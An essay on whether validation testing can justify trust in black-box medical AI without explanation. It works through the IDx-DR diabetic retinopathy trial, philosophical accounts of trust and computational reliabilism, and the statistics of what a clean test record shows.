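# Trust in AI based on testing history: can validation before deployment stand in for explanation?

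## What does it mean to trust an AI system because it was tested?

Many AI systems in medicine are black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the system produces its output. They can still measure how often the output is right. A system's testing history is the whole record of its measured successes and failures, before and after its release. It is a question for philosophy, as well as for medicine and statistics, whether that record can give anyone good reason to trust a system that nobody can fully explain. The question matters most for autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a person reviewing each case.

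Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best when it starts early. When a patient with diabetes visits a family doctor, a member of staff can photograph both eyes and have a program called IDx-DR analyse the pictures. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a positive result means that the program has found more than mild damage and the patient should see an eye specialist. A negative result means that it has not, and the patient should be screened again in a year. No eye specialist looks at the photographs, so if a negative result is wrong, a treatable disease may go unnoticed for a year. The program gives no reasons for its result, and most patients could not judge them anyway. The main evidence in the program's favour is a clinical trial.

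### The IDx-DR trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices across the United States. None had previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that the AI system, IDx-DR, was built to detect. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take a much better set, consisting of stereo images that covered more than twice as much of the retina and a scan that measured its thickness. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the stereo images by majority vote, without knowing what IDx-DR had found. The investigators used these grades as the reference standard for judging whether the system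 was right or wrong.

IDx, the company that makes the system, paid for the trial. To keep the company's hands off the result, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and held the images and results until the data were final. The investigators had also discussed the targets with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. They could make the full comparison for 819 patients:

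| | Disease, according to the readers | No or mild disease, according to the readers |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: refer | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR: negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model corrects the specificity for a change partway through the study, when the investigators started recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. Both figures exceed their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target. The formal test was whether the investigators could rule out a sensitivity under 75%, and they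 could.

Developers can often raise a system's sensitivity by accepting lower specificity. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reports on normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. On about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. It missed almost no abnormal scans, but it sent nearly two thirds of the healthy ones to a radiologist.

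A patient with a negative result wants to know how often negative results are wrong, which is not quite what either number measures. In the trial, 25 of 581 negative results were wrong, about 4%. Of the 238 patients whom IDx-DR would have referred, 65 (27%) did not have the disease. Both percentages depend on how common the disease is among the people tested, and the investigators had deliberately raised its share among the participants. Most of the missed cases were less serious. By the readers' grading of the photographs, 38 patients had disease that threatened their sight, and IDx-DR flagged 37 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a patient who prefers a human examiner should know about it.

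The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the agency's decision summary. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that the system is still in use under the name LumineticsCore. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), gives the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics and says that the manufacturer takes on contractual liability, which is exceptional. Its competitors include a system from Aeye Health that the FDA cleared for the same task in November 2022, according to Innolitics' *K221183*.

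### Trust, reliance and monitoring

A patient who accepts a negative result from IDx-DR and goes home is relying on the system, but many philosophers would hesitate to call this trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Annette Baier's view that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Disappointment is the fitting response when mere reliance goes wrong, as when a chair collapses. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues along these lines that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and fears that obliging patients to rely on AI will leave medicine with too little trust between people.

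That may well be right about betrayal, but the patient still has to decide whether to see an eye specialist as well. For this purpose, Ferrario and Loi (2022) give a more useful account in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, where they treat trust as reliance without monitoring. Monitoring covers whatever people do to check an output once they have decided to rely on the system, such as comparing it with their own judgement, asking a colleague or ordering another examination. The idea comes from older work on trust between people, where somebody who supervises another's every move relies on that person without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists how much vigilance it takes to cancel trust among the open questions.

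For Ferrario and Loi, a user has full-blown trust in a system when they monitor it little or not at all because they believe it is trustworthy, which Ferrario and Loi equate with being reliable. They illustrate the possible combinations of belief and monitoring with four physicians. A well-trained physician has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its workings with the engineers. This physician has good grounds for believing in the system and seldom checks it. A careful colleague also thinks the system does what it promises, but only under supervision, and so keeps checking it. An enthusiast checks as little as the well-trained physician does, but because of superficial talk among peers or a pleasant interface. A sceptic, who started work a few days ago and has never used the system, has no view of its reliability and checks everything.

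The enthusiast and the well-trained physician behave alike and differ only in their grounds, which a testing history is supposed to supply. A physician may have read good test results in a journal and still want to check the system, but not be free to do so. Ferrario and Loi deny that this physician trusts the system in their sense, because the physician's belief in it is not the reason for the lack of checking. Likewise, a patient who accepts the result only because the nearest eye specialist is three hours away does not trust the system in this sense, whatever the trial showed. For the patient to trust it, a second examination must be available and the patient must see no need for it.

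From here on, trust means relying on a system with little or no checking because one believes it is reliable. Trust is justified if good evidence shows that the system is reliable for the task at hand. I chose this definition partly for convenience, because the disciplines share no definition of trust in AI. Starke and colleagues, a panel of 18 experts from computer science, medicine, philosophy and neighbouring fields, started from that observation. One advantage of this definition is that researchers can observe and measure checking more easily than feelings of betrayal.

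### Warranted trust and its two sources

People can be right that a system is reliable but believe it for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) therefore considers what causes the trust. It calls a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", an explicit statement of what the system is supposed to do, if the system can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if this trustworthiness causes it.

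The contract for IDx-DR covers only the detection of more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera. The decision summary in Innolitics warns patients not to rely on the system to detect any other disease. In the trial, 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result. Those results were not errors under the contract, but a patient who took one to mean that their eyes were healthy would have trusted the system for something the contract didn't cover.

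Jacovi and Miller propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system worse or better at its task, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, it was based on something other than the system's performance. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good predictions, so users who judge by the interface will often be right. But they would still trust the product if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even while it does no harm.

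The patient in the clinic could pass this test without knowing any figures from the trial. Had IDx-DR been much worse, it would have missed its targets, the FDA would presumably have refused to authorise it, and the clinic would not be using it. Unlike trust based on the clinic's modern equipment, trust based on the authorisation therefore depends on the system's real ability, through a chain of people and institutions, provided that each would in fact have responded to poor performance. Ferrario and Loi accept the causal condition but distinguish it from justification, which concerns evidence, and they want trust to meet both. They also point out that a causal link does not determine how much trust is appropriate. A patient may respond to a real merit of the system and still trust it too much.

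According to Jacovi and Miller, warranted trust can come from two sources. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the system's actual reasoning, which has to agree with what the user already regards as sound, much as people believe a doctor who can cite respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluating how the system behaves, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses.

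Most patients cannot gain intrinsic trust in a medical AI system, however it is designed. Jacovi and Miller observe that even a small, perfectly readable model gives a layperson no intrinsic trust if the task calls for expert knowledge, because the layperson doesn't know what good reasoning about it looks like. Physicians are better able to judge that reasoning. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, suggests that the two sources of trust work at different stages of clinical adoption: "explainability fosters engagement, but validation governs deployment". Kelly's article proposes how health systems should organise their evidence, so its claim that validation governs deployment is partly a hope rather than a description of current practice.

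The extrinsic route, which Jacovi and Miller describe as "trust in the evaluation scheme", has its own conditions. The test cases must resemble the cases in which people will rely on the system, the answer key must be correct, and circumstances must not change much after testing. The score must also measure what the contract requires, so that a system that cannot keep the contract could not have passed. A high score alone does not show that these conditions are met.

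### Kinds of validation

Validation means testing a finished system on cases not used in its training and comparing its outputs with known answers or outcomes. Its strength depends largely on how closely the test resembles real use.

The weakest common form of testing uses held-out data. Developers set aside part of the data they collected, train the system on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. In medical imaging, the test cases then come from the same hospitals and cameras as the training cases, so a good score is little evidence that the system will work at another clinic.

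External validation tests a system on cases from places or times not represented in the training data. The review *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports an evaluation of EyeArt, another retinal system, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English national programme, with a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease requiring referral. For IDx-DR, *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* mentions a Dutch study in which sensitivity was between 79% and 91% and specificity between 85% and 94%, depending on the grading standard.

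In a prospective study, the investigators fix the system first and then recruit patients, under something close to working conditions. The prospective IDx-DR trial shows why this matters. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the trial's clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, patients not selected for clear images, and a stricter reference standard, which drew on more of the retina than the system could see.

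All of these designs measure accuracy. In a randomised trial with patient outcomes, investigators instead assign patients by chance to care with or without the system and compare what happens to them. This matters because a patient who never acts on a correct referral gains nothing from it, and accuracy figures don't measure this. Such trials are hard to run. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes the ACCESS trial, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. That is a real benefit, but the outcome was completed screening, so the trial doesn't show whether anybody kept their sight as a result.

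The ranking concerns designs only. A tiny prospective study may well be worth less than a huge external one.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation method shows, exactly or approximately, what in the input or inside the system produced an output. Some models need no separate method because people can read them directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. These models quickly become harder to read as they grow, and Ferrario and Loi doubt that a tree with a thousand nodes is any more readable than other models. For a black box, developers add an explanation afterwards, which usually approximates either the whole model or one output. Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about a skin lesion. An explanation method marks the parts of the image that counted most towards the system's answer, and the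 dermatologist overrules the system because those parts are far from the lesion.

IDx-DR can be partly explained. It has separate detectors for the signs that eye specialists look for, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another trained algorithm combines their findings into one result. People therefore know what each part is for. But most of the detectors are neural networks, and how they identify a haemorrhage from pixels is as obscure as in other neural networks.

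The dermatologist used an explanation of a single output when making a decision. Engineers or regulators can also use explanation to inspect a system once during development, without patients ever seeing the findings. Debates about whether medicine needs explainable AI can easily confuse these two uses. The US rule for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Title 21*, separates them fairly clearly. It requires manufacturers to document their algorithms and to report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values (how often positive and negative results are right) under the expected conditions of use, but it doesn't list an explanation of each patient's result as a requirement.

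A patient has some reason to want an explanation, because an overall score doesn't show whether their own result is one of the wrong ones. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it does well on certain kinds of case and badly on others. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but its users now know when to believe it. Jacovi and Miller add in a footnote that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases to which a system gives a 90% chance of disease turn out to have it. Checking this requires more testing but no explanation.

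Engineers who inspect a model once and see why it fails may be able to repair it, and they may notice that a test was too easy. Ferrario and Loi accept that such an inspection is useful but deny that it is necessary, even for a patient who would feel safer knowing that developers had done it. Computational reliabilism, the view that evidence from outside an algorithm's inner workings can justify belief in its output, also suggests that inspection isn't necessary.

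A patient receives a result, without an explanation, from an autonomous black-box system that did well in validation on patients of the same kind. Does the testing history, with or without evidence of calibration, justify the patient in accepting the result without a second examination? If it does, must somebody have used explanation methods beforehand to show that the testing was adequate?

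## Why might a good test record be enough without an explanation?

Philosophers who write about black boxes in medicine mainly debate two positions. According to the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the kind of evaluation required for drugs and medical devices. According to the Explanation View, a clinician is justified only if an after-the-fact explanation lets them understand why the system gave that output.

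The Validation View gives a sufficient condition and the Explanation View a necessary one, so they conflict over any system that did well in its trials but gives no reasons, such as IDx-DR. Both views could be false. Validation might be insufficient without something that no explanation would supply, such as regular checks on the clinic's camera, so a fault in the Validation View is not automatically a reason to demand explanations. Philosophers framed both views for clinicians, who can compare an output with everything else they know about a patient. Nobody makes that comparison when an autonomous system gives a negative result, so trust in that result has to depend more on the test record.

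### Treatments that worked before anybody knew why

The demand for explanations comes from an old and reasonable expectation that experts can give reasons for their conclusions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers know what loads it must carry and how steel and concrete behave under them. Other people can then use the explanation to check the design and object to it. Anyone who expects the same of a doctor, or of a program that does part of a doctor's work, will be suspicious of a black box.

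Defenders of the Validation View reply that medicine has always differed from bridge-building. Engineers can explain bridges because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often know that a treatment works long before anybody knows how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without understanding its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and it is still uncertain why it helps. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because patients who took them got better.

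Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they reasoned that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to come back. Only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants because of another theory that turned out to be wrong. In a trial called CARET, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers expected to protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, and presumably each was backed by a plausible theory.

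The argument also draws on a comparison with doctors, who adjust treatment from experience when a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials. A doctor often cannot say exactly what the adjustment is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently. If patients may rely on such judgement, opacity alone is a poor reason to refuse a program, whose accuracy is easier to measure. Refusing it can also lead to deaths or loss of sight. If a readable retinal system were five percentage points less sensitive than a black box, it would miss 50 more of every 1,000 people with the disease.

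Clinicians may use a black-box model only for the task on which investigators have tested it, preferably after a prospective comparison with existing care. Somebody must also keep checking its accuracy after release. A model tested on predicting which pneumonia patients will die under the usual care has not been tested on deciding who needs that care.

False theories of disease, such as the one behind radical mastectomy, are weak evidence that explanations of software will mislead, because engineers can inspect every number inside a program and nobody can inspect a tumour that thoroughly. The history does support a more general rule, that when a good trial and a plausible explanation disagree, patients do better if their doctors follow the trial.

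Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because the operator has to know how to control its possible failures. They also see not knowing how a drug works as a shortcoming that medicine should try to fix. If developers can build a transparent tool without losing too much performance, they should do so, and a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one.

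The radiography example shows that operators must know how their machine fails, but they can learn this without an explanation of how it works. Staff in the IDx-DR trial needed only four hours to learn to take usable photographs, and tests can show which photographs the system handles badly. A patient having a chest X-ray needs to know even less. Cinà and colleagues are surely right that nobody should be content with ignorance about drugs. This is compatible with the Validation View, which concerns what is enough for using a treatment today and leaves researchers free to find out more.

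Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They think thorough evaluation should be the default and that the need for an explanation depends on the application. A program that speeds up image reconstruction may not need one, but a program that predicts a patient's risk of complications may, so that clinicians can assess the reasons for the prediction. They would like developers to use explanations before a trial to discard models that make no clinical sense. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and trials of new drugs usually fail.

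That last fact supports both sides. Most of the failed drugs had made good clinical sense beforehand, so a plausibility check evidently lets through many drugs that later fail, but nobody knows how many more would have failed without it. Either way, the proposal gives developers a reason to use explanations when they choose what to test, not a reason for a patient to reject a system that has already passed.

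### What somebody can learn by running a black box

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than the Validation View. Shen claims in the subtitle that interaction with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. The argument distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists, although it may be making decisions about them. At level 1, they know about it and may see some inputs and outputs, but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it freely on any data but cannot see inside it. At level 3, they can also see how it works.

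Shen takes over the idea of a contract from Jacovi and Miller and spells it out as a distribution of cases, a set of tasks to measure on them, and a rule for what counts as success. The trustworthiness of a model *f* with respect to a contract *C* is then a probability:

P(*f* succeeds on *C* | *B*)

Here *B* is the evidence about the model's behaviour, which can come from tests or from knowledge of its design. The contract only concerns what the model does with its inputs, so somebody who can run the model on any input can gather all the evidence that matters. Level 2 is therefore enough without level 3.

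The proof is short because its conclusion follows mostly from the definition of trust. A person who wants a model to be right for good reasons will write a different contract, or deny that contracts of this kind capture trust. Being able to run a model at will is also very different from having run it a few hundred times. A black-and-white picture of 8 by 8 pixels has 2^64 possible versions, about 18 quintillion. A computer that tried a million of them a second would need more than half a million years, and somebody would still have to supply the right answers. Testers therefore have to sample, and the value of their results depends on the samples.

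Shen concedes that evaluation on level 2 can take "enormous effort". Shen advises testers who have plenty of cases from the intended use to measure performance on those directly. If cases are scarce or the contract is vague, inspecting the inside of the model can reduce the amount of data needed.

The article claims that black-box interaction is necessary, but its body limits this claim to "many real problems". An engineer may trust a short program after reading it. Reading becomes less adequate as programs grow, and nobody can determine how some programs behave without running them. A patient in a clinic is at level 1 and depends on testers who had better access. Shen's argument gives that patient a reason to care whether independent testers could run the system freely, but it does not show that the resulting test record is good enough.

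### Computational reliabilism

A finite test record can justify belief in a new result if the record is evidence that the process producing the result is reliable. This idea comes from reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, even if they know no optics, because eyesight is usually reliable in such conditions. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people in general already judge machine learning this way without saying so.

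Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, brought the view to medicine. In their example, an imaginary system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right because the system gets doses right most of the time.

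Durán and Jongsma also give a more formal statement, which compares a reliable system with a lucky one:

P(next results right | reliable system) > P(next results right | unreliable system, right so far by luck)

Suppose a program diagnoses patients by simulating a coin toss and has been right ten times in a row. Its chance of being right about the next patient is still one half. A good diagnostic system with the same ten successes has a much better chance, so what matters is the process that produced the record. The inequality sets no required level of reliability. In this example, a system that was right 51% of the time would satisfy it, but a patient needs a more demanding standard.

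Goldman's theory would count the patient as justified if IDx-DR is reliable, whether or not anybody knows it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) note in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism also requires people who rely on a system to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, which Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators.

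The most familiar way to test a system's reliability combines validation, as in the IDx-DR trial, with verification, in which developers check a program's computations against known solutions. Robustness analysis examines whether a result depends on the core features of a model or on incidental details of how its developers built it. For a retinal system, investigators might check whether the diagnosis stays the same when the photograph is slightly darker.

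A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is also an indicator, but it is mostly about methods that many systems share, so the testing history of a single system falls mainly under validation. Programmers keep techniques that have worked elsewhere and avoid those that have failed. Durán's later work mentions Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers had tested the software inadequately. The remaining indicator is expert knowledge, the judgement of the people who design, assess and approve the system.

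Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanation methods. Suppose that nobody can follow algorithm A, which classifies skin cancers. Developers add a method P, which indicates that A classifies them by the size, shape and colour of a mole. A physician sees P's heat map and believes they understand A. But P may have left out variables that A uses, or grouped them in a misleading way, and the physician cannot follow P either. If the developers add another method to explain P, the same doubt applies to it.

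This regress does not arise for a short decision tree, which people can read without any P. Even for a black box, reliabilists can't easily insist on the regress, because their own theory allows the physician to believe P without understanding how it works, provided that tests have shown that P usually describes A correctly. Such tests are hard to design because, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, there is no obvious standard for a correct explanation. The regress argument does show that an explanation of a black box needs its own evidence, so explanation cannot replace testing entirely.

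Durán and Jongsma do not make fully clear how much transparency computational reliabilism requires. They write in their abstract that more transparency "is not always necessary", but later in the article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. These claims are compatible if every system needs some transparency and only some systems need more. But in their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they present their view as an alternative to transparency that does not require anybody to open up the algorithm. They add that people can extend the list of reliability indicators and rank them. The most coherent version of the view therefore treats transparency as one more indicator, which helps when it is available.

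Even when a result is reliable, people can disagree about what to do with it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Physicians who accept the same estimate of the risk might still choose differently. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want physicians to assess recommendations and discuss treatment with patients, so their defence of black boxes does not extend to autonomous ones. The problem is milder with IDx-DR, whose developers fixed in advance how much disease calls for a referral. A patient who accepts its result also accepts that threshold.

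### A high score that justifies nothing

Durán (2026) changes the view in *Beyond Transparency* by defining reliability as a propensity, meaning a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A track record is only evidence of this propensity. Two retinal systems could have identical records on brightly lit photographs while only one of them would give correct results on dim ones. Under the new definition, they differ in reliability even if nobody ever takes a dim photograph.

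Durán also sorts the indicators into three groups. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates and validation. The second, scientific practice, covers expert knowledge and the system's connection to established theories and concepts. The third, which he calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate among scientists, attempts to replicate results, and acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned. Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient.

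His main example is a face classifier that Wu and Zhang presented in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions. The rest showed people whom courts had convicted or the police were looking for. A neural network sorted the photographs into criminals and non-criminals using facial features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which Durán reads as being right about 95% of the time. The AUC is actually the probability that the network scores a random photograph from the criminal group higher than a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

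Durán denies that a high test score justifies believing that a person is a criminal because a network classified their face that way. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with anything that criminologists or psychologists know about crime. Developers can also raise the score by choosing particular data and settings. Showing which facial features led to the classification would not help, because it would only repeat how the network reached its answer.

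Defenders of the Validation View can agree that the classifier is worthless and attribute this to faulty validation. The answer key recorded who had a conviction or was wanted, not who had committed a crime. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, the network may have learned to recognise the sources. The proportion of criminals in the photographs also differed from that in the general population. Suppose that one person in 100 belongs to the criminal group and that the classifier is right about 95% of each group. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five out of six accusations would be false. A competent evaluator could object to each of these faults without a theory of crime.

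A harder case would be a classifier that kept its accuracy on new photographs from many countries and sources. Durán would presumably still reject it for lack of a scientific basis, which is hard to reconcile with doctors' decades of prescribing lithium on the strength of results alone. His own discussion of drug discovery may resolve this, because it suggests that clinical testing can make up for much of the missing theory. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical literature and data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that finds patterns in data without using any medical theory. He argues that researchers should not accept its suggestion at face value, but could accept it once they had related it to what they know about the disease and clinical trials had shown the drug's value.

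The face classifier is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a high score is enough, but not to the claim that thorough validation is enough. Evaluators often need scientific knowledge, though, to work out which tests would be thorough. There is also a moral objection to calling people criminals because of their faces, which better accuracy would not remove. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* allows for this objection by distinguishing moral justification from epistemic justification, which concerns whether a belief is likely to be true.

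### Rare disasters and unexplained errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that reliabilists count errors without weighing how serious they are. In his view, a single grave error can require people to stop considering a system reliable, even if its success rate has hardly changed. In 1996, for example, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large for the 16-bit number in which the software tried to store it.

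Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) suggests several ways to respond to an error. One is to run the system again under the same conditions. If the error does not recur, people may attribute it to bad luck and keep their opinion of the system. This makes sense for a passing hardware fault, but a typical diagnostic network gives the same answer every time it receives the same photograph, so nearly all its mistakes would recur.

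Durán's other proposals are more useful. He says people should suspend judgement when a system is working outside the conditions that made it reliable, as when a face recogniser is used on people in surgical masks, and should replace an indicator when a better one becomes available. For mistakes that no indicator covers, he relies on scrutiny by the relevant community. NarxCare, a program that estimates a patient's risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A physician who went through her medical history could have found the mistake.

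Humphreys is right that a success rate can hide what matters most. But if one grave error were enough to disqualify a diagnostic method, patients could not rely on ophthalmologists either. The sensible response is to report serious errors separately, as the IDx-DR investigators did for sight-threatening disease. The objection changes what a good record must contain, but it does not refute the Validation View.

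Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names three further problems. One is warrant transmission, or how the merits of an indicator pass to a particular result. A system may be bad even if a skilled team built it with methods that worked well for other systems. Durán compares algorithms with microscopes, which people trust partly because the laws of optics went into their design. No comparable laws went into the design of most neural networks. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

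This problem affects validation least, because investigators test the same system that patients will later use. It therefore weakens the longer list of indicators more than the Validation View, and gives the patient a reason to trust the IDx-DR trial more than the reputation of the company's engineers.

Alvarado also asks whether anyone can explain an artefact's reliability without referring to its internal features. A thermometer gives correct readings because of how the liquid in it expands, and IDx-DR's accuracy must likewise come from something in its software, but that does not mean a user has to know what it is. People came to rely on thermometers by comparing them with one another and with boiling water. Knowing how a device works becomes important when someone wants to use it beyond the tested range. A person who knows that mercury freezes at about −39 °C knows that a mercury thermometer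 will stop working there without having to test it. With a black box, people have to find such limits by testing or stay within the conditions they have tested.

Opacity about errors is the most troublesome of Alvarado's three problems. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning goes wrong, people have no idea what to fix. The fault may lie in the program, the method or a change in the surroundings. The patient with a negative result knows that about 4% of such results in the trial were wrong, but not what the wrong ones had in common. The 4% figure is still useful for a patient like those in the trial. At a clinic with a different camera or different patients, however, an unknown cause of error might be harmless or might make a large share of the results wrong. The test record can therefore still support trust in cases that resemble the test,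 but the problem limits how far anyone can extend it to other cases.

### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt object to treating reliability as a property of the software, because the beliefs that computational reliabilism is supposed to justify are formed by people, who may read the same output differently. Their example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA. When its screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. The robot can also map radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who did not know this might think a contaminated laboratory was safe, even though the map was working as its designers intended.

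Schmidt and Blatt accept that a machine's reliability alone may be what matters if it makes its decisions without human involvement. IDx-DR comes close to this when it refers a patient, but the patient still forms a belief on reading the result. The trial supports the conclusion "I probably don't have more than mild diabetic retinopathy", but not "my eyes are healthy", since the result covers no other disease. This objection defeats any version of the view on which a good record justifies whatever the user concludes from the output. The remedy is to tell patients plainly what the result covers, and perhaps to test whether they have understood.

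Schmidt and Blatt also consider how reliable a system must be, which the formal definition doesn't specify. They use an example from the theory of knowledge. A driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean only a small fine, most people would say the driver knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be a disaster, they might deny this until the driver has checked the opening hours, although the driver's evidence is the same. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that when errors would do more harm, a system must be right more often and its users must have better reasons to believe that it is.

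Some philosophers deny that practical stakes affect knowledge. They can say that the driver knows just as much in both cases but should check before taking a large risk. Which side is right makes little difference to a patient, since both recommend more checking when more is at stake.

A simple calculation shows how the threshold moves. Let *p* be the probability that a negative result is wrong, *L* the loss if the disease goes unnoticed until the next screening, and *c* the cost of a second examination in money, time and trouble. If the second examination would find whatever the first one missed, it is worth having when

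*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

In the IDx-DR trial, the error rate was 25 in 581, so a second examination is worthwhile if the loss from a missed case is more than about 23 times the burden of the examination. But only one of the patients whom the system missed had sight-threatening disease. If that is the only loss the patient cares about, *p* falls to about one in 581, and the loss has to be more than 581 times the burden. Both probabilities are probably lower outside the trial, where the disease is rarer. The same record can justify trust for a patient who finds such visits difficult and might reasonably go home, but not for one with an eye specialist next door, who might still reasonably ask for a second opinion.

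Higher stakes require greater reliability, so passing a fixed mark can't make a system reliable enough for every purpose. But this doesn't support the Explanation View, because higher stakes may call only for a larger trial or a second examination.

Schmidt and Blatt doubt that evidence from outside a system can ever be enough. They argue that most users have to depend on certifiers, and that certifiers need a "construction model", a document that lists the system's main parts, how they work together, what problems the developers expect in particular uses and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would have little idea where errors might come from. The US rule for retinal software similarly requires manufacturers to document their algorithms. Such a document can describe a neural network's purpose, training data and known weaknesses without explaining how the network recognises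 a haemorrhage.

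## How much can a record of successful tests prove?

No finite number of tests can show that a system never fails. At best, testers can show that its failure rate is probably below some limit, and how low that limit can be depends mostly on the number of cases they have. The limit is easiest to calculate when the system has passed every test.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and a failure on one case makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without failing is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the failure rate were high, such a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate at which that luck would have had a probability below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves the equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

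*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

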